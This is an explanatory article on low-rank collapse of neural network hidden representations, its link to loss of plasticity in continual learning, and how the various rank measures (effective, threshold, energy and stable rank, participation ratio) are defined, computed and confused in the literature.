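# Low-rank collapse of hidden representations in neural networks trained by gradient descent, and how representational diversity is measured

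## What is a low-rank representation, and why might it matter?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through hidden layers. Each hidden layer represents the input as a list of numbers. Across many inputs, these numbers often vary in far fewer independent ways than the layer has room for, and the representation is then called low-rank. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, found an early example in ordinary image classifiers with ten classes. The last hidden layer had 512 or 2,048 units, depending on the model, but its activity lay mostly along about ten directions. Rank collapse is a large fall in rank, either during training or from one layer to the next. Some researchers see low rank as a reason why networks generalise well, while others see it as a reason why they stop being able to learn.

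### Layers, activations and gradient steps

A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is the unit's activation. A very common choice of function is ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, the next layer computes $\sigma(Wh + b)$, where $W$ is the table of weights, $b$ is the list of biases and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function.

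Training needs a loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight and bias. A gradient step moves all of these parameters, written $\theta$, a little way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of examples. The rule has no term for the variety of the activations, so any concentration of activations in a few directions is a side effect of reducing the loss.

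To study the variety, researchers run $n$ inputs through the network and record the activations of one layer with $d$ units. These activations form the representation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. Usually $n$ is much larger than $d$, so the rank is at most $d$.

### A layer of three units

A layer with three units might receive three images: one containing only an edge, one only a red patch, and one only a circle. In one version of the layer, each unit responds to a different image. In another, all three units respond only to the edge.

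| Image | Independent units: 1 | 2 | 3 | Copied units: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. The rank is 3 for the independent units and 1 for the copies.

Singular values give a more detailed description. A direction is a weighted combination of the three units whose squared weights add up to one, and it gives a list of values, one for each image. The largest singular value is the greatest length this list can have. The next is the greatest length among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. For the independent units, every direction gives a list of length 1, so the singular values are 1, 1 and 1. For the copies, the equal mixture of all three units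 has a value of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ on the edge, while directions at right angles to it, such as "unit 1 minus unit 2", give zero on every image. The singular values are therefore 1.73, 0 and 0. The squares add up to 3 in both cases, so the two layers have the same total activity and differ only in how it is spread across directions.

Real layers rarely contain exact copies. Suppose unit 2 also responds to the red patch with strength 0.01, and unit 3 to the circle with strength 0.01. The rank jumps back to 3, but the singular values change only slightly, to about 1.73, 0.01 and 0.006. This is why the literature on representations relies on summaries of the singular values and seldom on exact rank.

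The copied layer gives the red patch and the circle the same row, so no choice of weights in the layer above can make the network respond differently to them. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), offers the same intuition for networks that estimate how good a situation is: when the features occupy only a few directions, dissimilar situations can end up with similar features, and the network then has trouble assigning them different values.

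Copying is one way to lose rank. Another is for units to go silent. A dead unit outputs zero on all or nearly all inputs. With ReLU this happens when the weighted sum is always negative, and there the slope of the function is zero, so no gradient reaches the unit's incoming weights and they stop changing. Kill units 2 and 3 in the independent layer and its rank falls to 1 as well. The copied layer shows that rank can be just as low with no dead units at all. Klein and colleagues report that the two tend to occur together but consider the causal relation between them unclear. (They also discuss "dormant" units, whose average activation is low compared with the rest of the layer. Other papers use that word differently.)

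A table with many zeros does not necessarily have low rank, as the independent layer shows. Sanyal and colleagues saw the same thing in a classifier they had trained with a penalty favouring low rank in its last hidden layer. In an earlier layer, 39% of the activations were zero, yet it took more than 1,000 directions to account for 99% of the variance. In the last hidden layer, only 5% were zero, and about ten directions were enough.

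### Four different things called rank

Most of the debate about learning ability concerns the rank of activations across inputs, but papers with very similar titles often concern something else. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, warn that "low-rank structure" refers to several distinct phenomena, and they distinguish between weights, gradients, activations and the small matrices that engineers add for fine-tuning.

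Weight matrices are the likeliest source of confusion. In a network without nonlinear functions, the weights put a ceiling on the rank of the activations. Each layer's activations are then a product of weight matrices and the data, and a product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors:

$$\text{rank}(AB) \le \min(\text{rank}\,A,\ \text{rank}\,B)$$

ReLU removes the ceiling. Sanyal and colleagues give a two-line counterexample, with two inputs and three units:

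$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The weighted sums on the left have rank 1, since one row is the negative of the other. The activations on the right have rank 2. When the same group forced the weighted sums in a real network down to rank 100, the activations after ReLU had full rank. The change was smaller than "full rank" suggests, because the first 100 directions still held 94% of the variance.

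High-rank weights can also produce low-rank activations, either because of where the inputs fall or because the layer below has already lost its variety. Suppose the weight matrix is the identity, which has rank 3, and the inputs are (1, −1, −1) and (2, −1, −3). After ReLU the activations are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), which have rank 1. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) argues that SGD combined with weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at each step, lowers the rank of the weight matrices. Extending this claim to the activations of a nonlinear network takes a further argument, and according to Balzano and colleagues the theory is still almost entirely confined to linear networks.

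The representation matrix describes what one layer currently outputs. Two other matrices, the Hessian and the neural tangent kernel, describe how a network would respond to training. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along different directions in parameter space, and an eigenvalue near zero means almost no curvature in that direction. Each entry of the neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on the other. If the kernel has low rank, small steps can change the outputs in only a few patterns. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) attributes lost learning ability to a collapse of the Hessian's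 eigenvalues, which is a different claim from attributing it to a collapse of the activations.

The rank of the kernel is still connected to the rank of the representation. Suppose the network has a single output, computed as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. The gradient with respect to those weights is the list of activations, so the weights contribute $\Phi\Phi^{\top}$ to the kernel, where $\Phi$ is the representation matrix. This term has the same rank as $\Phi$. The earlier layers add terms that can raise the kernel's rank but never lower it, so a network may have a low-rank representation in its last hidden layer and a kernel of much higher rank.

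Finally, the tokens within one sequence can become similar. A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each. Its attention layers mix these vectors with one another. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in *Attention is not all you need* (2021) that in a stack of attention layers alone, all the token vectors of a sequence converge towards the same vector extremely fast as the stack gets deeper. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, counteract the effect. Many papers also call this rank collapse, and *Why "classic" Transformers are shallow and how to make them go deep* (2023) lists token uniformity, representation degeneration and representation anisotropy as other names.

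The rows here are tokens of one text rather than separate inputs, and the collapse proceeds through the layers rather than over training. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, study it at initialisation, before the first gradient step. Often the term does not refer to a literal loss of rank. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, define it by the distance of the tokens from their average, and acknowledge in a footnote that the name may be a poor one, because the rank can stay full however small that distance becomes. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) reports experiments in which token vectors kept full rank while lying close to a low-dimensional arrangement. A model could also give every token in a document the same vector but use a different vector for each document.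 Each document's token matrix would then have rank 1, while a representation matrix built from many documents could still have full rank.

### Losing plasticity is not the same as forgetting

Developers usually train a network, freeze its weights and deploy it. In continual learning, one network is trained on a sequence of tasks, or on data whose distribution keeps changing. This would let a language model take in new facts, or a coding agent adapt to an unfamiliar codebase, without costly retraining from scratch. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two distinct and opposing problems that can arise.

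Catastrophic forgetting occurs when learning a new task changes weights that an old task relied on, so the network's performance on the old task drops. A common measure, which *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) uses, is the network's best accuracy on the old task minus its accuracy on that task at the end of training.

Loss of plasticity is damage to a network's ability to learn new things. Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting but removes all plasticity, whereas resetting them to fresh random values at the start of every task gives it the plasticity of a new network but erases everything it has learned. Low rank is relevant here mainly as a suspected cause of lost plasticity.

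Klein and colleagues make the definition precise by comparison with a newcomer. Take the network that has been through all the earlier tasks, train it on the latest one, and record its loss. Then train a freshly initialised network of the same design on that task alone, with the same optimiser and the same budget. The loss of plasticity is the difference:

$$C = L(\theta_{\text{continued}}) - L(\theta_{\text{fresh}})$$

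A positive value means that the earlier training has done harm. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, use a different measure. They interrupt training at intervals, test how efficiently a copy of the model learns Vietnamese, a language absent from its training sequence, and compare the result with the same model's result early in training. The two measures can give different results. A model that already knows eight languages may learn a ninth faster than a fresh network would, because some of its knowledge transfers, but more slowly than it would have billions of words earlier.

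"Learning" is also ambiguous. It can mean reducing the loss on new training data, which is trainability, or doing well on examples the network has not seen. Klein and colleagues describe work in which networks remained trainable but did worse on unseen examples, so anyone who claims that low rank harms learning needs to specify which meaning they intend.

### The puzzle

Low rank is often considered helpful when a network learns a single fixed task. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images and that classification requires far fewer quantities than there are pixels. A network that keeps a few directions and drops the rest may therefore lose mostly noise. The same paper found that low-rank solutions often generalised well on natural data. The benefit may be small,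 though. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, which studied weights, found that low rank was unnecessary for good generalisation and associated with only a slight improvement.

The layer with three copied units is adequate for detecting edges, but as it stands it is useless for a new task such as telling red patches from circles. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view of their results in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, where rank fell as plasticity did. They say the fall is "not necessarily a problem" in itself, since gradient training seems to favour low-rank solutions anyway, but that such a solution may be a bad starting point for learning something new. Each task begins with the representation the previous one left behind, so the losses of rank could add up.

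The favorable and unfavorable views of low rank can therefore both be right, at least in principle, because one concerns the end of a task and the other concerns the beginning of the next. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) notes that research on low-rank bias deals mainly with final rank and much less with how rank develops during training.

It is still uncertain whether low rank causes poor learning. Gradient descent changes the hidden layers as well as the output layer, so a network can change its initial representation. The copied units could in principle become different again and begin to respond to red patches and circles. The main question is whether gradient descent actually does this in a reasonable number of steps. Low rank might also only accompany the real cause, since Dohare and colleagues saw it appear together with dead units and growing weights. In one of their experiments,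 a method that shrinks the weights and adds a little random noise to them preserved plasticity almost completely, even though it left the network with a lower effective rank than ordinary training did.

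## How is representational diversity measured?

Exact rank is 3 for both the nearly copied units and the three independent ones, so researchers use graded measures of rank. Several such measures exist, and their values for the same layer can differ by a factor of hundreds. Two different formulas often share one name in the literature.

### Why exact rank fails on real data

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero. On a computer, very few are exactly zero, and Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues point out in *RankMe* (2022) that round-off error alone can change the count dramatically. Even faint random noise, added independently to every activation, almost always makes the rank as large as the matrix allows.

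Rank is usually estimated by counting only the singular values above a tolerance. Garrido and colleagues set the tolerance to the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times about $10^{-7}$ for 32-bit numbers. With 25,600 inputs, the tolerance is about 0.26% of the largest singular value. This excludes singular values that come from round-off, but noise in real activations can easily exceed the tolerance, and a direction just above it adds as much to the count as the strongest one.

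Most of the alternatives are based on finding how many equally strong, orthogonal dimensions would be equivalent to the uneven ones in the data. This number need not be whole, and it is smaller when the variables are more strongly correlated. Del Giudice (2020) explains the idea with examples from personality psychology.

A layer of five units with singular values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 shows how the measures differ. We assume for now that each unit's activation averages zero over the inputs. The exact rank is 5.

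### Effective rank and threshold rank

Effective rank comes from signal processing, where Roy and Vetterli introduced it in *The Effective Rank* (2007). Divide each singular value $\sigma_k$ by the sum of them all, so that they become shares $p_k$ adding up to one, then take the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a total is divided:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

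In the example, the singular values sum to 16, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.260 + 0.173 + 0.173 = 1.300, and $e^{1.300} \approx 3.67$.

Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. They illustrated the difference using a four-by-four matrix with a correlation parameter $\rho$. The exact rank stays at 4 for any $\rho$ strictly between −1 and 1, while the effective rank falls from 4 at $\rho = 0$ to about 1.5 at $\rho = 0.9$.

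In self-supervised learning, the same quantity is called RankMe. A self-supervised network learns from unlabelled images, typically by giving similar outputs to two altered versions of the same image, and a common failure is that the outputs occupy only a few dimensions. To choose between training runs without labels, Garrido and colleagues computed the effective rank of the outputs, adding a tiny constant to each share to keep the calculation stable. Across 110 models, a high value was necessary for good classification but did not guarantee it. They advise comparing RankMe only between runs of the same training method, because other factors also affect performance.

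Threshold rank is a different kind of count. It is the smallest number of singular values, starting from the largest, that make up a set share of their sum. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\text{srank}_\delta = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\Big\}$$

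and set $\delta = 0.01$, which makes the share 99%. In the example the running shares are 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 93.75% and 100%. Only the full set reaches 99%, so the threshold rank is 5. It is still 5 at a 95% threshold, and drops to 4 at 90%.

### Measures that use the squared singular values

When each unit's activations average zero, the variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value. The squares here are 64, 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 86. Squaring widens the gaps between the values, so the first direction accounts for half the sum of the singular values but 74% of the variance.

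The energy rank is the threshold rank computed from these squares. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) uses it with a 99% threshold. The earlier finding by Sanyal and colleagues, that about ten directions held 99% of the variance, is a count of this kind. In the example, the running shares are now 74.4%, 93.0%, 97.7%, 98.8% and 100%. Four directions fall just short of 99%, so the energy rank is 5. With a 95% threshold, it is 3. Because the same layer can have different energy ranks, there is good reason to distrust one reported without its threshold.

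Three further measures need no threshold. One is the entropy rank of the squared values, which replaces $p_k$ in the effective-rank formula with $q_k = \sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, the share of the variance along direction $k$. The entropy is then about 0.779, so the entropy rank is $e^{0.779} \approx 2.18$.

The participation ratio, popular in neuroscience, uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the covariance matrix of the units, which are proportional to the squared singular values when the units average zero:

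$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{86^2}{64^2+16^2+4^2+1^2+1^2} = \frac{7396}{4370} \approx 1.69$$

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count of nonzero eigenvalues. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $D$. One more tiny eigenvalue would raise the exact rank to $D+1$ but would hardly change the participation ratio.

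Stable rank compares the total with the largest term alone:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{86}{64} \approx 1.34$$

These measures belong to one family, defined for any order $a$ other than 1 by $N_a = \big(\sum_k q_k^a\big)^{1/(1-a)}$. Order 0 gives the exact rank, the limit at order 1 gives the entropy rank of the squared values, order 2 gives the participation ratio, and the limit at infinity gives the stable rank. Higher orders give the strongest directions more weight, so the values fall from 5 to 2.18, 1.69 and 1.34. Effective rank uses the order-1 formula with unsquared shares, which gives weak directions more weight.

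Roy and Vetterli interpret effective rank as the average number of significant coefficients needed to describe a random vector. In their derivation, the variance along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k$, but in a representation matrix it is proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, so the number with that meaning is 2.18, not 3.67. Effective rank is still a reasonable index of evenness, but it isn't a literal count of the directions that matter for reconstructing the activations.

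The next table shows how the measures change after removing the three weakest directions, doubling the strongest, or replacing the layer with one of 512 units that has a single very strong direction and many weak ones.

| Measure | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | Tail removed: 8, 4, 0, 0, 0 | Top doubled: 16, 4, 2, 1, 1 | One value of 1,000, then 511 values of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 5 | 2 | 5 | 512 |
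| Threshold rank, 99% | 5 | 2 | 5 | 497 |
| Effective rank | 3.67 | 1.89 | 2.83 | 15.6 |
| Energy rank, 99% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Energy rank, 95% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy rank of squares | 2.18 | 1.65 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Participation ratio | 1.69 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Stable rank | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Threshold rank depends heavily on the tail. In the last column it is 497, close to the full width, although one direction holds more than 99.9% of the sum of squares. Stable rank and participation ratio have the opposite weakness, since they may barely change when a layer loses three of its five directions. Effective rank falls between these extremes. It fell from 3.67 to 2.83 when the strongest direction doubled, even though no direction had become weaker. A drop in effective rank therefore does not show that a network has lost features, because one feature may have grown instead.

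The decay exponent describes the shape of the covariance spectrum instead of counting directions. Researchers estimate it by sorting the eigenvalues in decreasing order and fitting a straight line to their logarithms against the logarithm of their position. If $\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$, the slope is $-\alpha$, and a larger $\alpha$ means faster decay and fewer strong directions. For a layer of 512 units with this spectrum, the participation ratio is about 28 when $\alpha = 1$ and about 2.5 when $\alpha = 2$.

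*Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) reports that eigenvalues in the intermediate layers of several image networks follow such a power law, and that networks with $\alpha$ closer to 1 tend to do better on later tasks. *The Devil is in the Frequency* (2022) compares two image models by this exponent and treats 1.76 as a sign of better representations than 1.86.

A straight line may not fit the points well. In the five-value example, a least-squares line through all the points gives an exponent of about 2.8, but one through the first three gives about 2.5, because the eigenvalues don't follow a power law. The problem is most serious when a representation has collapsed and its eigenvalues fall abruptly to almost nothing. Garrido and colleagues found that the power-law assumption failed on the outputs from which they computed RankMe. When they used the decay exponent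 to choose a learning rate for one method, the selected run had 36.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The run selected using RankMe had 59.7%.

### The same name for different formulas

In their paper on reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, Kumar and colleagues call the threshold rank "effective rank". Dohare and colleagues call it "stable rank" in their experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In the same article, for an experiment on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, they use Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula and call that "effective rank". In their survey, Klein and colleagues also call the threshold rank "effective rank" and describe it as the number of directions that explain a given share of the total variance. That description fits the energy rank, which uses squared singular values, but their formula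 sums unsquared ones. In the example, at a 95% threshold, the threshold rank is 5 and the energy rank is 3.

The abbreviation "srank" is also ambiguous. Kumar's paper uses it for the threshold rank, but *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

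| Source | Name in the source | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and Vetterli | Effective rank | Effective rank |
| Garrido and colleagues | RankMe | Effective rank, plus a tiny constant in each share |
| Kumar and colleagues | Effective rank, srank | Threshold rank, 99% |
| Klein and colleagues | Effective rank | Threshold rank |
| Dohare and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Stable rank | Threshold rank, 99% |
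| Dohare and colleagues, shuffled digits | Effective rank | Effective rank |
| Sun and colleagues | Stable rank, srank | Stable rank |
| Wang and colleagues | Energy rank | Energy rank, 99% |

"Stable rank" as defined in Dohare's CIFAR-100 experiment is 5 for the same layer that has a stable rank of 1.34 under the definition in Sun's paper, so the two values aren't directly comparable. Different measures can also show opposite trends. If the singular values of a layer change during training from 10, 10, 10, 0.1, 0.1 to 30, 3, 3, 3, 3, the threshold rank rises from 3 to 5, while the effective rank falls from 3.1 to 2.7. Two groups could both report "effective rank" for this network, and one could correctly find growth while the other correctly found collapse.

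### Choices that change the number

Even with the formula fixed, several decisions about the representation matrix affect the result. The first is whether to subtract each unit's mean. The layer of three independent units has an effective rank of 3. Now add 10 to every activation. The next layer can cancel this with its biases, so no information has gone, but the singular values become 31, 1 and 1, and the effective rank drops to 1.31. Subtracting the means gives singular values of 1, 1 and 0 in both cases, and an effective rank of 2. (Three points around their own average can span at most two directions.)

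Subtracting each unit's mean before measuring rank matters for ReLU networks because their activations are never negative. Every active unit therefore has a positive mean, and the largest singular value may mostly reflect these means. The formulas for threshold rank and effective rank in the papers by Kumar, Dohare and Garrido do not include this subtraction. Chun and colleagues say it is common practice before computing a participation ratio. They warn that subtracting each row's mean (the average over all units for one input) generally gives a different dimensionality.

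The number of inputs matters as well. Exact rank can't exceed the number of rows, so a batch of 256 inputs caps the rank at 256, however wide the layer. Softer measures suffer from small samples too. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule, assuming that the data are centred, that all inputs and all units have similar overall strength, and that the quantities are large:

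$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\Big] \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $d$ is the number of recorded units, and the true value is the one that unlimited inputs and units would give. Without the $1/d$ term, if the true value is 100, then 100 inputs give a measured value of about 50, and 2,000 inputs give about 95.

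The bias arises because the formula averages products of activations over pairs of inputs, including pairs of an input with itself. Chun and colleagues remove nearly all of it by leaving out every term in which an index repeats. On artificial data with a known dimensionality of 50, their corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. On a language model with 4,096 units per layer, the uncorrected estimate from about 48 sentences was much too low, though it preserved the rough pattern across layers.

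No such rule covers all the other measures, so researchers check whether adding inputs changes the result. Garrido and colleagues chose 25,600 inputs this way. Dohare and colleagues used 2,000 for the shuffled digits.

Width raises partly the same issue. In neuroscience, the $1/d$ term corrects for neurons that an electrode missed. In an artificial network, one can record every unit, so no correction is needed if the question is about that particular layer. The term matters when comparing networks of different sizes. By the rule above, with unlimited inputs and a true value of 100, a random selection of 128 units would have a participation ratio of about 56, and a selection of 512 would have about 84. Trained narrow networks aren't random selections from wide ones, so these figures are only a guide to how much width alone might change the participation ratio. Dividing the rank by the width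 can also mislead, because an effective rank of 64 in a layer of 128 units is a larger fraction of the width than 128 in a layer of 2,048, but represents fewer directions. It is safer to report both the rank and the fraction, and to compare each trained network with its own value at initialisation.

Studies also differ in which layer they measure. Kumar's group measured the last hidden layer. Dohare's group did the same in the CIFAR-100 experiment but averaged over the network for the shuffled digits. An average can hide large differences between layers. In the image transformers that Sun and colleagues trained on a long series of tasks, for example, effective rank stayed fairly steady in the early blocks but shrank quickly in the deeper ones. For RankMe, Garrido and colleagues compute the rank after extra layers that are used only during training, but the representation people later use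 comes from before those layers.

Rescaling individual units can change effective rank and stable rank without changing what the network computes. Multiplying the whole representation matrix by a constant doesn't affect any of these measures, but multiplying a single column can. Roy and Vetterli note that swapping rows or columns is the only elementary operation that preserves effective rank. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same. If this is done to one of the three independent units, the singular values go from 1, 1, 1 to 10, 1, 1, effective rank falls from 3 to 1.76, and stable rank falls from 3 to 1.02. This drop can't show that the network distinguishes fewer inputs, but it isn't meaningless, because gradients depend on the scale of the weights and activations, so future training would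 change. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation removes the effect, but also amplifies units that contain little except noise.

Finally, the measured rank depends on the inputs. If the three independent units are shown only edges, their rank is 1, because two of them never respond. For the shuffled digits, Dohare and colleagues measured rank just before training on each new task. Kumar and colleagues drew their inputs from the training data, which in their online experiments was a store of the agent's recent experience. If the agent starts to visit fewer kinds of situation, the measured rank can fall even when the network hasn't changed. Ranks measured on related sets of inputs may still agree well. Garrido and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between models' ranks on ImageNet and on other image collections, though the relation was looser for a collection of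 car photographs that overlaps little with ImageNet.

### What the singular values leave out

None of the measures above uses labels, so none can show whether the remaining directions are the ones a task needs. For example, shuffling the rows of a representation matrix so that each image receives another image's activations would make a classifier on top of the layer useless, but it wouldn't change the singular values or any of these measures.

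Wang and colleagues proved this by constructing a small ReLU network with $n$ possible inputs and an effective rank of $n-2$, out of a possible $n$. The task is to output 1 on one input, −1 on another and 0 on the rest, but the hidden layer outputs zero on the two inputs with nonzero targets, so the output weights receive no gradient. Because the output weights also start at zero, the hidden weights receive no gradient either, and the network never improves at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide network of the same design with random hidden weights can, with high probability, remove nearly all of the error in one step. The example is deliberately artificial, so whether rank predicts learning in ordinary networks is an empirical question.

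Singular values also measure spread only along straight lines. If a layer placed its inputs on a closed curve winding through 50 dimensions, the participation ratio might be near 50, even though one number, the position along the curve, would identify each input. To detect this, Chun and colleagues adapt their estimator to small neighbourhoods, where the curve is almost straight.

Low rank can have different causes, and two further measurements help distinguish them. The first is the share of dead units. If $m$ of the $d$ units output zero on every input, the rank is at most $d-m$. For the shuffled digits, Dohare and colleagues counted the units that output zero on all 2,000 sampled images, and for CIFAR-100 they counted those active less than 1% of the time.

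Many papers instead count dormant units, using a score that Klein and colleagues set out. A unit's score is its average absolute activation divided by the average for its layer, and the unit is dormant if its score is below a chosen threshold. If one unit averages 100 and the other nine in its layer average 1, the nine score about 0.09 and count as dormant at a threshold of 0.1, even if they all respond to their inputs in useful ways.

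Sun and colleagues use a third definition, which is easy to misread. They define the fraction of active units as the probability that a unit is positive on an input, averaged over the units, and the inactive fraction as one minus that. The three independent units each respond to one image in three, so their inactive fraction is two thirds, even though no unit is dead and the rank is full.

Similarity between units is the other useful measurement. Dohare and colleagues say that units become similar to each other as plasticity declines, but support this with rank rather than a direct comparison. A direct one is simple: compute the correlation $r$ between the activations of every pair of units. If each unit has been scaled to the same variance, the average of the squared correlations, $\overline{r^2}$, determines the participation ratio:

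$$\text{PR} = \frac{d}{1 + (d-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

In a layer of 512 units, pairwise correlations of magnitude 0.1 reduce the participation ratio to about 84, and correlations of magnitude 0.3 reduce it to about 11. The ratio can be low even when no two units look alike. The individual correlations are more informative than their average because they show whether the low ratio comes from a few groups of near-copies or from weak correlations throughout the layer.

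### How to report a rank

1. Write out the formula, including any threshold and whether it squares the singular values.
2. Name the layer and its width, and give the value at initialisation.
3. Say whether you subtracted the units' means or rescaled the units.
4. Say how many inputs you used and where they came from, and use the same ones at every checkpoint. If the tasks change, measure on old and new inputs separately.
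5. Repeat the calculation with half the inputs. If the value moves much, the sample is too small.
6. Plot the singular values themselves, and give the share of dead units with its definition.

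## Why does gradient descent concentrate activations in a few directions?

Gradient descent only reduces the loss, so if activations concentrate in a few directions, something about how networks learn must favour those directions. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Networks may learn strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones. Weight decay may erase whatever recent gradients do not reinforce. Noise from small batches may make units more alike or drive them to zero. Each explanation rests on its own assumptions, and most of the proofs concern weight matrices, so extending them to activations requires a separate argument.

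### Strong directions grow first

Unequal growth is easiest to see in a deep linear network, which stacks layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. The layers multiply into one matrix, $W = W_N \cdots W_1$, so the stack can't compute anything a single layer couldn't. But it learns differently, because each layer's gradient contains the weights of the other layers.

Take two layers with one unit each. The output is $w_2 w_1 x$. Write $\sigma = w_1 w_2$ for the product, let $s$ be its correct value, and use the loss $\tfrac12(s-\sigma)^2$. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

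$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s-\sigma), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s-\sigma)$$

The product rule then gives $d\sigma/dt = (w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s-\sigma)$. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 2\sigma$ and

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

The speed of learning has $\sigma$ as a factor, so a product near zero hardly changes, even though its error is largest then. A single layer trained on the same loss would instead follow $d\sigma/dt = s - \sigma$ and change fastest at the start.

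Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived the corresponding equation for whole matrices and any number of layers $N$:

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = -N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(W),\, u_r v_r^{\top}\big\rangle$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th singular value of $W$, and $W$ maps the input direction $v_r$ to the output direction $u_r$, scaled by $\sigma_r$. The inner product is the slope of the loss with respect to $\sigma_r$ alone. The factor in front comes from having multiple layers, and it is small whenever $\sigma_r$ is small.

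The derivation assumes infinitely small steps and layers that start out "balanced", meaning that $W_{j+1}^{\top}W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^{\top}$ for each pair of adjacent layers. Weights that all start near zero are approximately balanced. Recovering the simple equation, with one copy per direction, also requires two layers, squared error, uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and singular directions that already match those of the target.

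Suppose the target has singular values 4 and 1, and both directions start at 0.001. The equation has an exact solution, $\sigma(t) = s/\big(1 + (s/\sigma_0 - 1)e^{-2st}\big)$, where $\sigma_0$ is the starting value.

| Time | Strong direction (target 4) | Weak direction (target 1) | Effective rank of the product | Effective rank of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
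| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.052 | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 1.85 |
| Limit | 4 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.89 |

The last column describes the activations. Because the layers are balanced, the hidden layer's singular values are proportional to the square roots of the product's singular values, so its effective rank follows the same pattern but dips less.

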